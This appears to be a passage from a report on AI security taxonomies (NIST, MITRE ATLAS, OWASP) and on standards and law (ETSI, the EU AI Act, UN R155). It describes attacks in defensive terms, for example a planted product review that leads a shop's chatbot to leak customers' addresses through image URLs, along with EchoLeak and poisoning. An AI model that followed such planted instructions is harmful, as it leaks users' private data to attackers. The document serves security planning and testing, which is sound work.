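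This goal covers how the attacker defeats the restriction, whatever they want to do afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues reason that the same techniques often work on different models and for different kinds of misuse. A jailbreak that produces malware therefore belongs in the same category as one that produces hate speech.

Only technical restrictions count, such as safety training or the developer's instructions to the model. A user who merely breaks the terms of service has not attacked the model in this sense.

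### How the identifiers work

Every identifier in the index begins with NISTAML, followed by a number. The first two digits show the broad heading: .01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy, .04 for misuse and .05 for supply-chain attacks. A third digit shows the attack class. For example, evasion is NISTAML.022 and backdoor poisoning is NISTAML.023, so both come under integrity. The index contains 23 three-digit identifiers.

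The prefix of an attack's ID does not always match the attacker's goal. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, which has the prefix for availability attacks, but the index also lists it under integrity and privacy. The class describes how the attacker reaches the system, which can serve any of these goals. A planted instruction can reduce a chatbot's availability by making it carry out a long, pointless task before it answers, or by telling it that it may not use its search tool. The instruction violates integrity if it produces a false summary, and privacy if it makes the chatbot forward private email. All of these attacks are NISTAML.015, so a team that records only that ID loses the attacker's goal. In the email case, adding NISTAML.03 records that the attack violated privacy.

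Direct prompt injection has a single identifier, NISTAML.018, which appears under four goals because a user can also employ it to enable misuse. Model poisoning has three identifiers: .011 when it harms availability, .026 when it harms integrity and .051 when it comes through the supply chain. Someone who searches an incident database only for NISTAML.026 will miss model poisoning cases filed under the other two. The index adds to the difficulty by listing the supply chain, which is a route into the system, beside the attacker's goals.

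The index also differs from the text in places. The text uses NISTAML.016 for availability attacks through indirect prompt injection and NISTAML.017 for time-consuming background tasks, but the index omits both. The index lists NISTAML.037 under privacy as "Training Data Attacks", but the text uses it for training-time attacks, where it discusses data and model poisoning.

In a planning note of 3 June 2025 on the web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report, NIST acknowledged an error on page x, the first page of the index. The two missing entries would belong on that page, among the availability attacks on generative AI. But NIST did not specify the error and only referred readers to a list of potential updates, so the error may or may not be this omission. Until NIST corrects the index, a team that uses the identifiers should also give each attack's name and the section it comes from.

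### Two attacks classified line by line

Vassilev and colleagues discuss versions of both attacks listed in the table. They cite the black and white stickers that Eykholt's team put on road signs, and they describe how a model connected to an email account could be made to forward messages to an attacker.

| Field | Stickers that make a stop sign look like a speed limit | Web page that makes a chatbot leak email |
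|---|---|---|
| System type | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
| Life-cycle stage | Deployment | Deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Integrity (NISTAML.02) | Privacy (NISTAML.03) |
| Attacker's capability | Testing data control | Resource control |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box in Eykholt's tests | Usually black-box |
| Attack class | Evasion (NISTAML.022) | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) |
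| More specific entry | Black-box evasion (NISTAML.025), if the attacker does not know the model | Compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039) |

A security team can use the system type to decide which attacks to leave out of its tests. An ordinary sign classifier can't follow written instructions, so its developers don't have to test it for prompt injection. They would have to if they replaced it with a vision-language model.

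Both attacks take place during deployment, so the team has to test the finished product and watch how it behaves in use. Inspecting the training data would not reveal either attack, and a valid signature on the model file would not protect against them.

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a failure in those tests. For the stop sign, the tester checks whether the classifier gives the wrong answer. The chatbot may answer correctly while sending a copy of the user's email to a stranger, so the tester also needs a record of every tool the chatbot used and every address it contacted.

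The capability field records where the attacker can affect the system. A carmaker can't stop people from putting stickers on public signs, so it has to build a car that can handle them. A chatbot's developer can't control what people put on the web either, but can decide whether the chatbot may read a stranger's web page while it has access to the user's mailbox.

How much the attacker knows about a system affects how a test result should be interpreted. Eykholt's team knew the design of the classifiers it fooled, whereas Wang's team had no access to the production cars' software and rarely succeeded. Both teams used evasion attacks to violate integrity, so their results would look directly comparable if a record left out the attacker's knowledge.

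Secrecy protects the chatbot less, because an attacker can get query access by opening an account with the same service, then try different wordings until one works.

Two careful analysts could still choose different entries for the leaked email. The attack is also an integrity violation, because the chatbot does a task for the attacker instead of its user, and NIST describes some attacks as a blend of integrity and privacy. The more specific entries also overlap. NIST puts leaks from an email account under NISTAML.039, but it mentions leaks through automatically loaded images under NISTAML.036, which covers information from conversations with the user. EchoLeak stole internal company documents by loading an image, so it fits both descriptions.

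None of the five fields records how likely an attack is, so stickers that work once in an empty car park get the same entry as stickers that work every day at a busy junction.

### What changed between the editions

NIST numbered the first edition e2023, although it came out in January 2024. In it, Vassilev and colleagues listed an extra attacker goal for generative AI, "abuse", which they defined as repurposing a system's intended use for the attacker's objectives. Their examples included promoting hate speech, inciting violence and creating malicious code.

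The 2025 definition of misuse is narrower, because it requires the attacker to get around a technical restriction. Suppose a criminal asks a model with no safety training to write malware, and the model does so. This was abuse under the first edition, but it is not misuse enablement under the second, because there was no restriction to defeat. The change makes sense in a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, since the criminal hasn't attacked the model. But a team can't simply relabel its old "abuse" cases as "misuse".

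The first edition also had a section on abuse through indirect prompt injection. The second edition has no equivalent section, and lists injections that spread by email and recommendations for fraudulent products under integrity. It also broadens the heading "direct prompt injection" to "direct prompting attacks", which covers jailbreaks of models that have no developer instructions to override, though the index still uses "prompt injection".

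The index and its identifiers were new in 2025. Before then, people could cite an attack only by its name or by a section of the report. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) expects the index to help universities design courses and to prepare for a software interface to the taxonomy.

The second edition also gives more space to agents. The first listed them last among five common practices that expose language models to attack. The second has a short section on them, which warns that an attacker could hijack an agent to run any code or steal data from the system it works in. It also lists AgentDojo, a set of tests for how vulnerable agents are to instructions in the data their tools return.

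NIST says security research on agents is still in its early stages, and its section on agents has no identifier of its own. A hijacked agent is therefore classified the same way as a hijacked chatbot without tools, although it can do far more damage.

The supply-chain section is longer in the second edition and has a different focus. The first edition explained that a downloaded model file can contain ordinary malicious code, which runs when a program opens the file. The second has no section on this flaw. It covers more kinds of dependency, including outside data, models and plug-ins, but concentrates on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of AI. It gives poisoned third-party models their own identifier and advises developers to treat models as untrusted parts of a system. Malicious code in model files is still a danger, and Vassilev's slides from 2025 warn about it.

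The 2025 edition also adds cases of evasion outside the laboratory. ID.me, an American identity-verification service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. Researchers also found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The makers of these examples had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using a computer search like Eykholt's. The other cases concern malware detection and email protection, and none involves a car.

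Vassilev's slides describe the taxonomy as "maintained annually" and include a placeholder for an edition numbered e202X. More than 18 months after the second edition, NIST's page for Vassilev and colleagues' report lists no newer one. The 2025 edition is therefore still current, although it predates many of the attacks on agents described earlier.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, describes how attacks on AI systems unfold. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began the project with Microsoft and others in 2020 under a different name and relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. ATLAS divides attacks into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as gaining access to a model, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

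This division suits attacks with several steps. An attacker who copies a sign classifier to design stickers that fool it carries out two attacks in NIST's taxonomy, model extraction and evasion. A copy of ATLAS's data held by MISP, an open-source project for sharing information about threats, describes how the first leads to the second. It lists access to the model's interface as one technique (AML.T0040) and crafting adversarial data with the copied model as another (AML.T0043). ATLAS also has an entry for physical countermeasures, such as adversarial patterns on stickers (AML.T0008.003).

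MITRE supports the ATLAS techniques with case studies, and it can use the same method to analyse new systems. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, to these techniques. By putting the attack steps in order, the investigators identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers depend on. Blocking one of these may stop several attacks.

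Vassilev and colleagues cite several ATLAS case studies in which researchers fooled commercial malware detectors, and they note that none of these led to attacks in the wild. CyberDefenders nonetheless describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity rating that indicates the level of evidence for each technique. A technique rated "feasible", for example, has worked in a research or academic setting. Users can now filter the whole collection by this rating.

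ATLAS changes much faster than NIST's taxonomy. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. CyberDefenders lists ATLAS 2026.05, last modified on 27 May 2026, as the current release, but there may be later ones.

In September 2025, ATLAS had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. EC-Council, which trains and certifies security specialists, has since counted 16 tactics, 170 techniques and 57 case studies. The 170 techniques probably include sub-techniques, in which case the comparable number for 2025 is 112.

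Much of this growth concerns agents and language models. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their contributions, including banks, security companies and a hospital operator, but no carmaker. This may be one reason the recent additions are more useful to a company with a chatbot than to a carmaker.

### The OWASP list

OWASP ranks risks instead of cataloguing attacks. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers products built on large language models, and the latest edition appeared in August 2026. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the order:

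1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

The entries are of different kinds. Prompt injection is a method of attack, sensitive information disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a design fault where an assistant has more tools or permissions than it needs. The attack in which a web page makes a chatbot leak email involves the first two and usually the third, because the chatbot has access to a mailbox while it reads a stranger's text.

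The 2026 edition of the OWASP list was the first to compare experts' votes with records of actual incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) puts the number of incidents at 7,714 and reports that the list is still based mainly on the vote, which sometimes disagreed with the records. Invicti claims in its headline that the top risk "almost didn't make it". One possible explanation is that victims often notice the stolen data but never find the sentence that caused the theft.

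Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in an announcement by OWASP (2026), says that votes and incidents matched most clearly for excessive agency. Its third-place ranking is therefore better supported than prompt injection's first-place ranking. But the ranking covers language-model applications in general, so a company can't use it to identify the main risk to its own product. For example, excessive agency poses little risk in a chatbot with no tools and no access to private data.

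### Using the three together

| | NIST AI 100-2 | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it classifies | Attacks, by five dimensions | Attackers' tactics and techniques | Risks to language-model applications |
| Main evidence | Research literature | Research and documented incidents | Expert votes compared with incidents |
| Ranking by importance | No | No | Yes |
| Latest edition | March 2025 | 2026.05, last modified 27 May 2026 | August 2026 |
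| Stickers on a road sign | Evasion | Physical countermeasures, as one step | Outside its scope |
| Web page that leaks email | Indirect prompt injection, with privacy as the goal | Prompt injection, as one step | Prompt injection, information disclosure and often excessive agency |

OWASP maps its 2026 list to both NIST and ATLAS and has published a separate guide linking its advice to other security frameworks. Such mappings save work but can't be exact. For example, OWASP's "unbounded consumption" overlaps with at least two of NIST's entries: energy-latency attacks (NISTAML.014), which increase the time or power a model uses, and time-consuming background tasks (NISTAML.017), which are missing from the index.

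A carmaker can apply all three to a voice assistant that reads messages aloud. Only NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS apply to conventional sign recognition, and neither ranks attacks by how dangerous they are on the road.

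## How attack categories become requirements for AI products

A company can look up "indirect prompt injection" in NIST's taxonomy and still not know what to build, or when it has done enough. To turn the category into a requirement, the company first writes a threat model, which describes who might attack its product, how, and with what result. It then chooses security controls, the technical or organisational measures that reduce the risk. Finally, it tests the controls and keeps the evidence, which an auditor can check.

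### A shop's chatbot, step by step

Suppose an online shop adds a chatbot to its website. For customers who have logged in, it can look up orders, change delivery addresses and summarise product reviews, which anyone with an account can post.

The security team starts with a named attack, indirect prompt injection with privacy as the attacker's goal. Its threat model then describes how that attack would work in the shop. An attacker posts a product review that contains instructions. When another customer asks about the product, the chatbot reads the review, looks up that customer's orders and adds their home address to the URL of an image on the attacker's server. When the chat window requests the image, it sends the home address to that server. EchoLeak got data out of Copilot in much the same way. The team needs the threat model because the taxonomy entry would be the same for a chatbot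 that couldn't see any orders.

The team also lists a direct attack, in which a customer asks for somebody else's order, perhaps claiming to be that person's husband. Ordinary software can prevent this. The order database returns only the logged-in customer's orders, and it identifies the customer from the login, which the model can't change.

That rule does not stop the planted review, because the attacker wants the logged-in customer's orders. The shop therefore lets the chat window show images and links only from its own site. It also switches off the order and address tools whenever a review is in the model's input. This makes the chatbot less convenient, since a customer can no longer ask in one question whether the shoes they ordered run small.

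Each control needs a test with a stated pass mark. For the login rule, a tester requests another customer's order and expects a refusal every time. The model's response to a planted review is less predictable, so the testers need many attempts. They make a copy of the shop, fill it with invented customers who each have a unique false address, and post reviews containing instructions. Then they search everything the chatbot sends out for those addresses.

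Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts with the tools left on, and none succeeds. The shop can then be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no successes in 300 attempts only about 5% of the time. This estimate covers only the kinds of wording the testers tried. Even at 1%, about one in every 100 conversations about the product would leak a customer's address, so the shop has good reason to keep the controls that do not depend on the model.

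The evidence has to state which version of the model the team tested, along with the developer's instructions, the tools and their permissions, and the list of sites from which the chat window may load images. Once the chatbot is in use, the shop also needs a log of what the chatbot read, which tools it used and which addresses it contacted. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a NIST workshop from May 2026, where participants warned that ordinary network and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection. They also found incidents hard to reproduce, because an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions. The shop should therefore save the model's input at the time. It should also protect the log, which will contain customers' details.

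An auditor can pick one threat and follow it through these records. For the planted review, the auditor finds the rule about images, checks it in the live shop, repeats some of the tests and compares the current settings with those in the test report. If the marketing department has since allowed product photos from suppliers' websites, the auditor can see from this comparison that the tests were sound but no longer cover the product's current settings.

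The shop can reuse the resulting record. When its supplier replaces the model, the shop knows which tests to repeat, and it can write a specific requirement into the contract instead of asking for a "secure" chatbot. A regulator investigating a leak can ask for the threat model, the test results, the settings and the log from the day of the leak. If the threat model never mentioned reviews, that suggests the shop did not prepare for attacks through them. A data protection authority in the EU can already demand such records, because customers' orders are personal data and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires appropriate security, including regular testing where appropriate.

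### ETSI's thirteen principles

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has turned much of this process into requirements. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) covers AI models and systems, including deep neural networks and generative AI. ETSI did not design it for academics who build systems only for research and not for deployment. The standard groups thirteen principles into five phases of a product's life.

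| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
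| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Most principles name the parties mainly responsible for them. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and system operators deploy or maintain it. Data custodians control data permissions and integrity. A shop that buys a finished chatbot is a system operator, and also a developer if it adapts the model. It is also the data custodian for its order records and reviews, and its customers are end-users.

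These roles matter most when a developer can't remove a threat, as with prompt injection. The standard then requires the developer to tell the system operator, and the operator to tell the end-users.

Some of the roles are badly drafted. ETSI defines affected entities as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, which presumably means they are affected indirectly. One provision requires end-users to protect sensitive data, such as training data, but an end-user may be a customer asking a chatbot about a parcel, who has no reason to know the standard exists.

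### "Shall" and "should"

In an ETSI standard, "shall" introduces a requirement and "should" a recommendation. To claim conformity, a company has to meet every requirement that applies to it, but it may depart from a recommendation. Neither word gives the standard the force of law. ETSI standards may use "must" only in direct quotations. The table matches the steps in the shop example to some of ETSI's provisions.

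| Step | Provision | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Analyse threats and manage security risks | Shall |
| Threat model | Address attacks specific to AI | Should |
| Control | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems | Shall |
| Test | Test before deployment | Shall |
| Test | Use independent testers with relevant skills | Should |
| Evidence | Log system and user actions | Shall |
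| Evidence | Analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches | Should |

A shop could therefore conform even if nobody reads the logs it collects. It could also do all its own testing, which would be cheaper but would miss problems that the chatbot's builders overlooked.

ETSI's uses of "shall" and "should" are sometimes hard to reconcile. Under Principle 2, a developer "shall" keep an audit trail that covers how it manages models, datasets and prompts over their lifetime, but under Principle 8 it "should" keep a log of changes to the system prompt, ETSI's term for the developer's instructions to the model. Two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a developer without such a log conforms.

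ETSI addresses data poisoning in both its recommendations and its requirements. It recommends that threat modelling "address AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". Model inversion here means inferring sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs. ETSI requires developers who use public data to record how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it, because "discovery of poisoned data is likely to occur after training (if at all)". It also recommends that they record each page's web address and the time of collection.

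A developer that records when it collected each web page can use the dates to narrow down which data might be poisoned after an attack is reported, although the records do not detect poisoning themselves. If a website's owner reports that an attacker altered its pages in March, the developer can check whether it collected them that month. Without the dates, it might have to treat everything from the site as suspect.

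The standard mentions indirect prompt injection only once, in the introduction's list of security risks, and not in any of the provisions. The closest requirement is that companies design AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, so the planted review would count. But the requirement gives no success rate, number of attempts or description of the attacker. The shop and its auditor would have to agree on these before either could say whether 300 failed attempts were enough.

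The provision on permissions is more useful to the shop because it doesn't require anyone to predict how a model will behave. An auditor can list what the chatbot can do, ask why it needs each permission and check for the risk assessment. If the shop never uses the chatbot for refunds but the chatbot can issue them, the chatbot fails the provision whether or not anyone can trick it.

ETSI accepts that some risk will remain after a company has applied its controls. System operators may consider cost and their own tolerance of risk when choosing controls. A large retailer and a small one could therefore both conform but have quite different levels of protection. ETSI has published separate guidance, TS 104 216, on assessing conformity.

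The standard lists the first edition of NIST's taxonomy as background reading for Principle 3, alongside MITRE ATLAS and material from OWASP. A company doesn't need any of these references to conform, but it can use NIST's names to check that it hasn't overlooked an attack.

### From a British code to a European standard

The standard began as British government guidance. In January 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which also had thirteen principles. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the standard builds on this code and on earlier NCSC guidelines for developing AI securely. The standard's definition of end-users still refers to the expectations that "the voluntary Code" places on developers and others.

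ETSI first issued the requirements as a technical specification in April 2025. It then put them through the formal procedure for a European Standard, which allowed the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries to comment. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. The national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

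ETSI calls its AI security standard the first global one to set minimum requirements across the whole life cycle, although it is formally a European standard. ETSI has mapped the requirements to NIST's draft profile and Singapore's guidelines, which could spare an international company some duplicated work. The accompanying guide, TR 104 128, includes a customer-service chatbot among its examples, so a shop has some help interpreting the general wording.

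### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

Many organisations already manage security with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. A shop's chatbot belongs mainly to the first area, and Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives customer service as an example of that area.

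NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) includes a sample entry for outcome PR.AA-01 of the existing framework, which covers managing identities and credentials for users, services and hardware. The profile adds that an AI system may need its own identity, so that the organisation can trace what the system did. The entry also cites detailed controls and a mitigation in MITRE ATLAS. In the shop, the chatbot would get its own account on the order database, so after a leak the log would show whether the chatbot or a member of staff had opened an order.

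The entry doesn't specify how the shop should prevent the leak, and its priority may change. NIST had given each outcome one of three priority levels, but reviewers wanted clearer definitions of the levels and an explanation of how NIST had chosen them. In April 2026, NIST offered four options, including removing the priorities.

The profile is unfinished. Megas and colleagues released the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports more than 1,400 comments. NIST planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026, but in mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no later draft.

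The new name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has not changed documents it had already issued, so anyone searching for this work needs both terms.

### How an overlay links an attack to a control

NIST's other project deals with individual controls. NIST SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adapts a selection of them to a particular use. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until October 2026, when NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS).

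In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. NIST starts with the attacks in the 2025 taxonomy and looks for controls that address them. It then identifies which of these controls an organisation should already have if it follows the catalogue's baseline for moderate-impact systems. Finally, it tailors the selected controls, including some from that baseline, to each use. One of the two uses in the outline is screening job applications with a model that the employer updates as it hires people.

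Least privilege (control AC-06) gives each person or program only the access it needs. The outline links it to model poisoning (NISTAML.011) and data poisoning (NISTAML.013). To poison the recruitment model by altering its stored training data, an attacker needs write access to that data. The outline therefore suggests separate identities for the programs that train, run and monitor the model, each with access only to the data it needs. An auditor can test this by logging in as the program that scores applications and trying to change a training record.

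This would not stop a job applicant from sending in a misleading CV that later becomes training data, because the applicant is supposed to submit a CV. The outline proposes other relevant controls, including input checks and records of where data came from, but does not develop them.

It details 11 controls, five of which are already in the moderate baseline. It leaves the wording of all 11 unchanged and mainly adds explanations of how they apply to AI. This fits NIST's view, in its April slides, that the controls for AI will be largely similar to those for other software. The approach suits organisations that already use the catalogue, though it may give too little weight to attacks like prompt injection, which have no close equivalent in ordinary software.

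Some links also look provisional. The outline connects SC-05(03), a control against denial of service, only to NISTAML.031, a privacy attack in the taxonomy. An availability identifier would seem more natural, because denial of service makes a system unavailable.

The shop would need NISTIR 8605B, the volume on generative AI, and probably NISTIR 8605D, the one on agents, because its chatbot uses tools. NIST has published neither. For now, the security team could itself link least privilege to indirect prompt injection and use SC-07(10), which concerns data leaving a system, for the rule on images. An auditor should treat these links as the shop's own reasoning, because NIST has not made them.

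Even the predictive volume is late. NIST aimed to publish a first draft early in the US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the date to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June 2026. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing newer than the outline when it was updated on 20 October 2026.

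On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published SP 2400-102, a draft successor to the 2025 edition of the taxonomy behind the overlays, with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and gives them their own index. If the final version keeps that index, NIST will have attack identifiers better suited to a chatbot with tools, but it will need to check the overlays' existing links to the taxonomy.

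### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act makes cybersecurity a legal duty, but only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their makers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

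The list in Article 15 closely resembles NIST's categories, so a manufacturer can use NIST's taxonomy to check which attacks it has covered. Like ETSI's provisions, the article doesn't name prompt injection, but an injected instruction that changes what a high-risk system does would still come under the general duty to resist interference by outsiders.

A system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, access to education or credit scoring, with some exceptions. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products already covered by EU law, although vehicles have their own rules. Consumer chatbots that answer questions about orders, recommend products, help with writing or provide entertainment are normally in neither group. Their providers generally have to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system, but they have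 no duties under Article 15.

The shop's chatbot is therefore not high-risk, even though it has access to thousands of home addresses. It would probably become high-risk if the shop also used it to assess whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. The classification depends on what the system decides about people, and much less on how much data an attacker could steal through it. The GDPR partly fills that gap by requiring security for personal data whatever the system's classification.

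An authority can ask for a high-risk system's technical documentation, which has to cover the cybersecurity measures. But for most of the uses on the list, the provider assesses its own conformity without an outside auditor.

Article 15 sets no test or pass mark. European standards are supposed to supply the detail. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the one intended for cybersecurity, prEN 18282. Because prEN 18282 is still a draft, it is not yet a harmonised standard, and following it gives no presumption of conformity.

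ETSI says EN 304 223 can also support the Act's cybersecurity provisions, and it has published a mapping between the two. The mapping can help a company organise its evidence, but it doesn't create a presumption of conformity either. Buyers can easily confuse "European Standard" with "harmonised standard" in a supplier's brochure, so they should ask for the Official Journal reference.

Delays to the standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the duties apply, a regulator can't enforce Article 15 against, for example, a recruitment system that an applicant can manipulate with hidden text.

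### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, may cover some of the chatbots that the high-risk rules leave out. It applies to products with digital elements, which include software as well as devices. Manufacturers have to assess cybersecurity risks, design the product accordingly and deal with vulnerabilities after the sale. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting began on 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties follow on 11 December 2027.

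A chatbot that exists only on the shop's website is probably outside this law, because the shop is providing an online service and not a product. If the shop offers an app that customers install, the app is a product. Processing on remote servers counts as part of the app when the manufacturer is responsible for the processing software and the app couldn't perform one of its functions without that processing. The same chatbot could therefore come under the law when a customer opens it in the app.

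Some high-risk AI products also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act. Such a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 demands. The manufacturer must still address Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements separately, and its risk assessment can't omit poisoning or adversarial examples just because the rest of the product is ordinary software.

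### ISO/IEC 27090

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on security threats and failures in AI systems. In 2025 it was a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national bodies vote and comment on the text. A company citing it in a contract should check its current stage in ISO's catalogue, because requirements based on a draft may not match the published version.

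ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so a company would not normally seek certification against it. A company can be certified against ISO/IEC 27001, which covers how an organisation manages information security in general. ETSI lists ISO/IEC 27001 among its references, but not ISO/IEC 27090. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may show that the shop has a process for managing risks, but a buyer would still have to ask whether that process covers planted reviews.

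### Who uses these documents

There is little public evidence that manufacturers have adopted the new AI documents. National standards bodies had to adopt EN 304 223, but companies don't have to. ETSI's article promises lower compliance costs and stronger protection, yet it names no company that conforms and gives no figures for costs or use.

The comments on NIST's profile show considerable interest, though many may have come from organisations that want it changed before they use it. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records calls for consistent terms, worked examples and guidance tied to specific risks. Participants also discussed how stable the profile would be over time. A company has reason to hesitate before reorganising its records around priorities that NIST may drop.

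Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that the profile could still become an unofficial benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and people who sue after a breach. SP 800-53, the catalogue behind the overlays, is a precedent. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, contractors must implement it under federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services. The overlays are much less binding at present, since NIST lets organisations use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

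Wide adoption of a standard would not show whether attacks succeed less often. Researchers would have to compare similar products with and without the controls, or the same products before and after the controls were added. This would be difficult because companies that adopt a standard early may already have had better security. Recorded incidents might even rise at first, since a shop that starts logging every address its chatbot contacts may find leaks that had been happening for months.

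## How vehicle rules describe and rate cyber-attacks

Unlike a shop adding a chatbot to its website, a carmaker in the EU needs official approval before it can sell a new model. This type approval, granted by a national authority, certifies that a vehicle type meets the rules. UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) made cybersecurity part of it. The EU has applied R155 to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024.

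### Approving the company and the car

Governments agree on R155 and similar rules in a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Under the current text, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), an authority assesses both the manufacturer and the vehicle.

The manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management system, a set of processes and responsibilities for finding risks, reducing them, testing vehicles and responding to attacks. The system must cover development, production and the years after production until no vehicle of the type is in operation. The authority certifies it for up to three years and can withdraw the certificate sooner.

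For each vehicle type, the manufacturer then has to identify the critical parts, carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test the protection. The authority, or a technical service working for it, checks the documents and tests a vehicle to see whether it has the documented measures. It tests only a sample of the measures, focusing on the risks that the assessment rated high. If a manufacturer rates altered road signs as a low risk, the authority may never test for them.

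After the sale, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles for attacks, including by analysing vehicle data and logs, and report to the authority at least once a year. The report must cover new attacks and confirm that the protection still works. This monitoring is better suited to detecting intrusions than stickers on road signs, because a car that misreads a stop sign may log nothing unusual. It is unclear who takes over these duties if a manufacturer closes down while its cars are still on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle regulations, Germany raised this question at the UN in May 2026.

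R155 doesn't set minimum performance levels, so each approval authority sets its own. Before granting its first approval, an authority must upload these levels and its methods to a shared database, where other authorities have 14 days to comment. This lets them challenge an unusually lenient authority, but a buyer can't look up how well an approved car resisted a particular attack.

### What the threat list covers

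Annex 5 of R155 lists 30 numbered threats with 67 examples. The threats concern the manufacturer's servers, communication channels, software updates, human mistakes, external connections, the vehicle's data and code, and weaknesses such as poor encryption. The Jeep hack would fit several entries, including forged messages on the internal network and access points that let an attacker get around network separation.

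Three entries on the list deal with false signals or sensors, and a fourth could apply to a tampered model. The list does not mention road signs, machine learning or training data.

| Entry | What it covers | Mitigation in the annex | AI attack it might cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Forged messages, such as satellite positioning signals | Check that messages are authentic and unaltered | False position data |
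| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | False lidar echoes |
| 27.1 | Hardware or software built to enable an attack | Good development practice | A model with a backdoor |
| 32.1 | Physical manipulation, such as a magnet that falsifies a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | An altered sign, by analogy |

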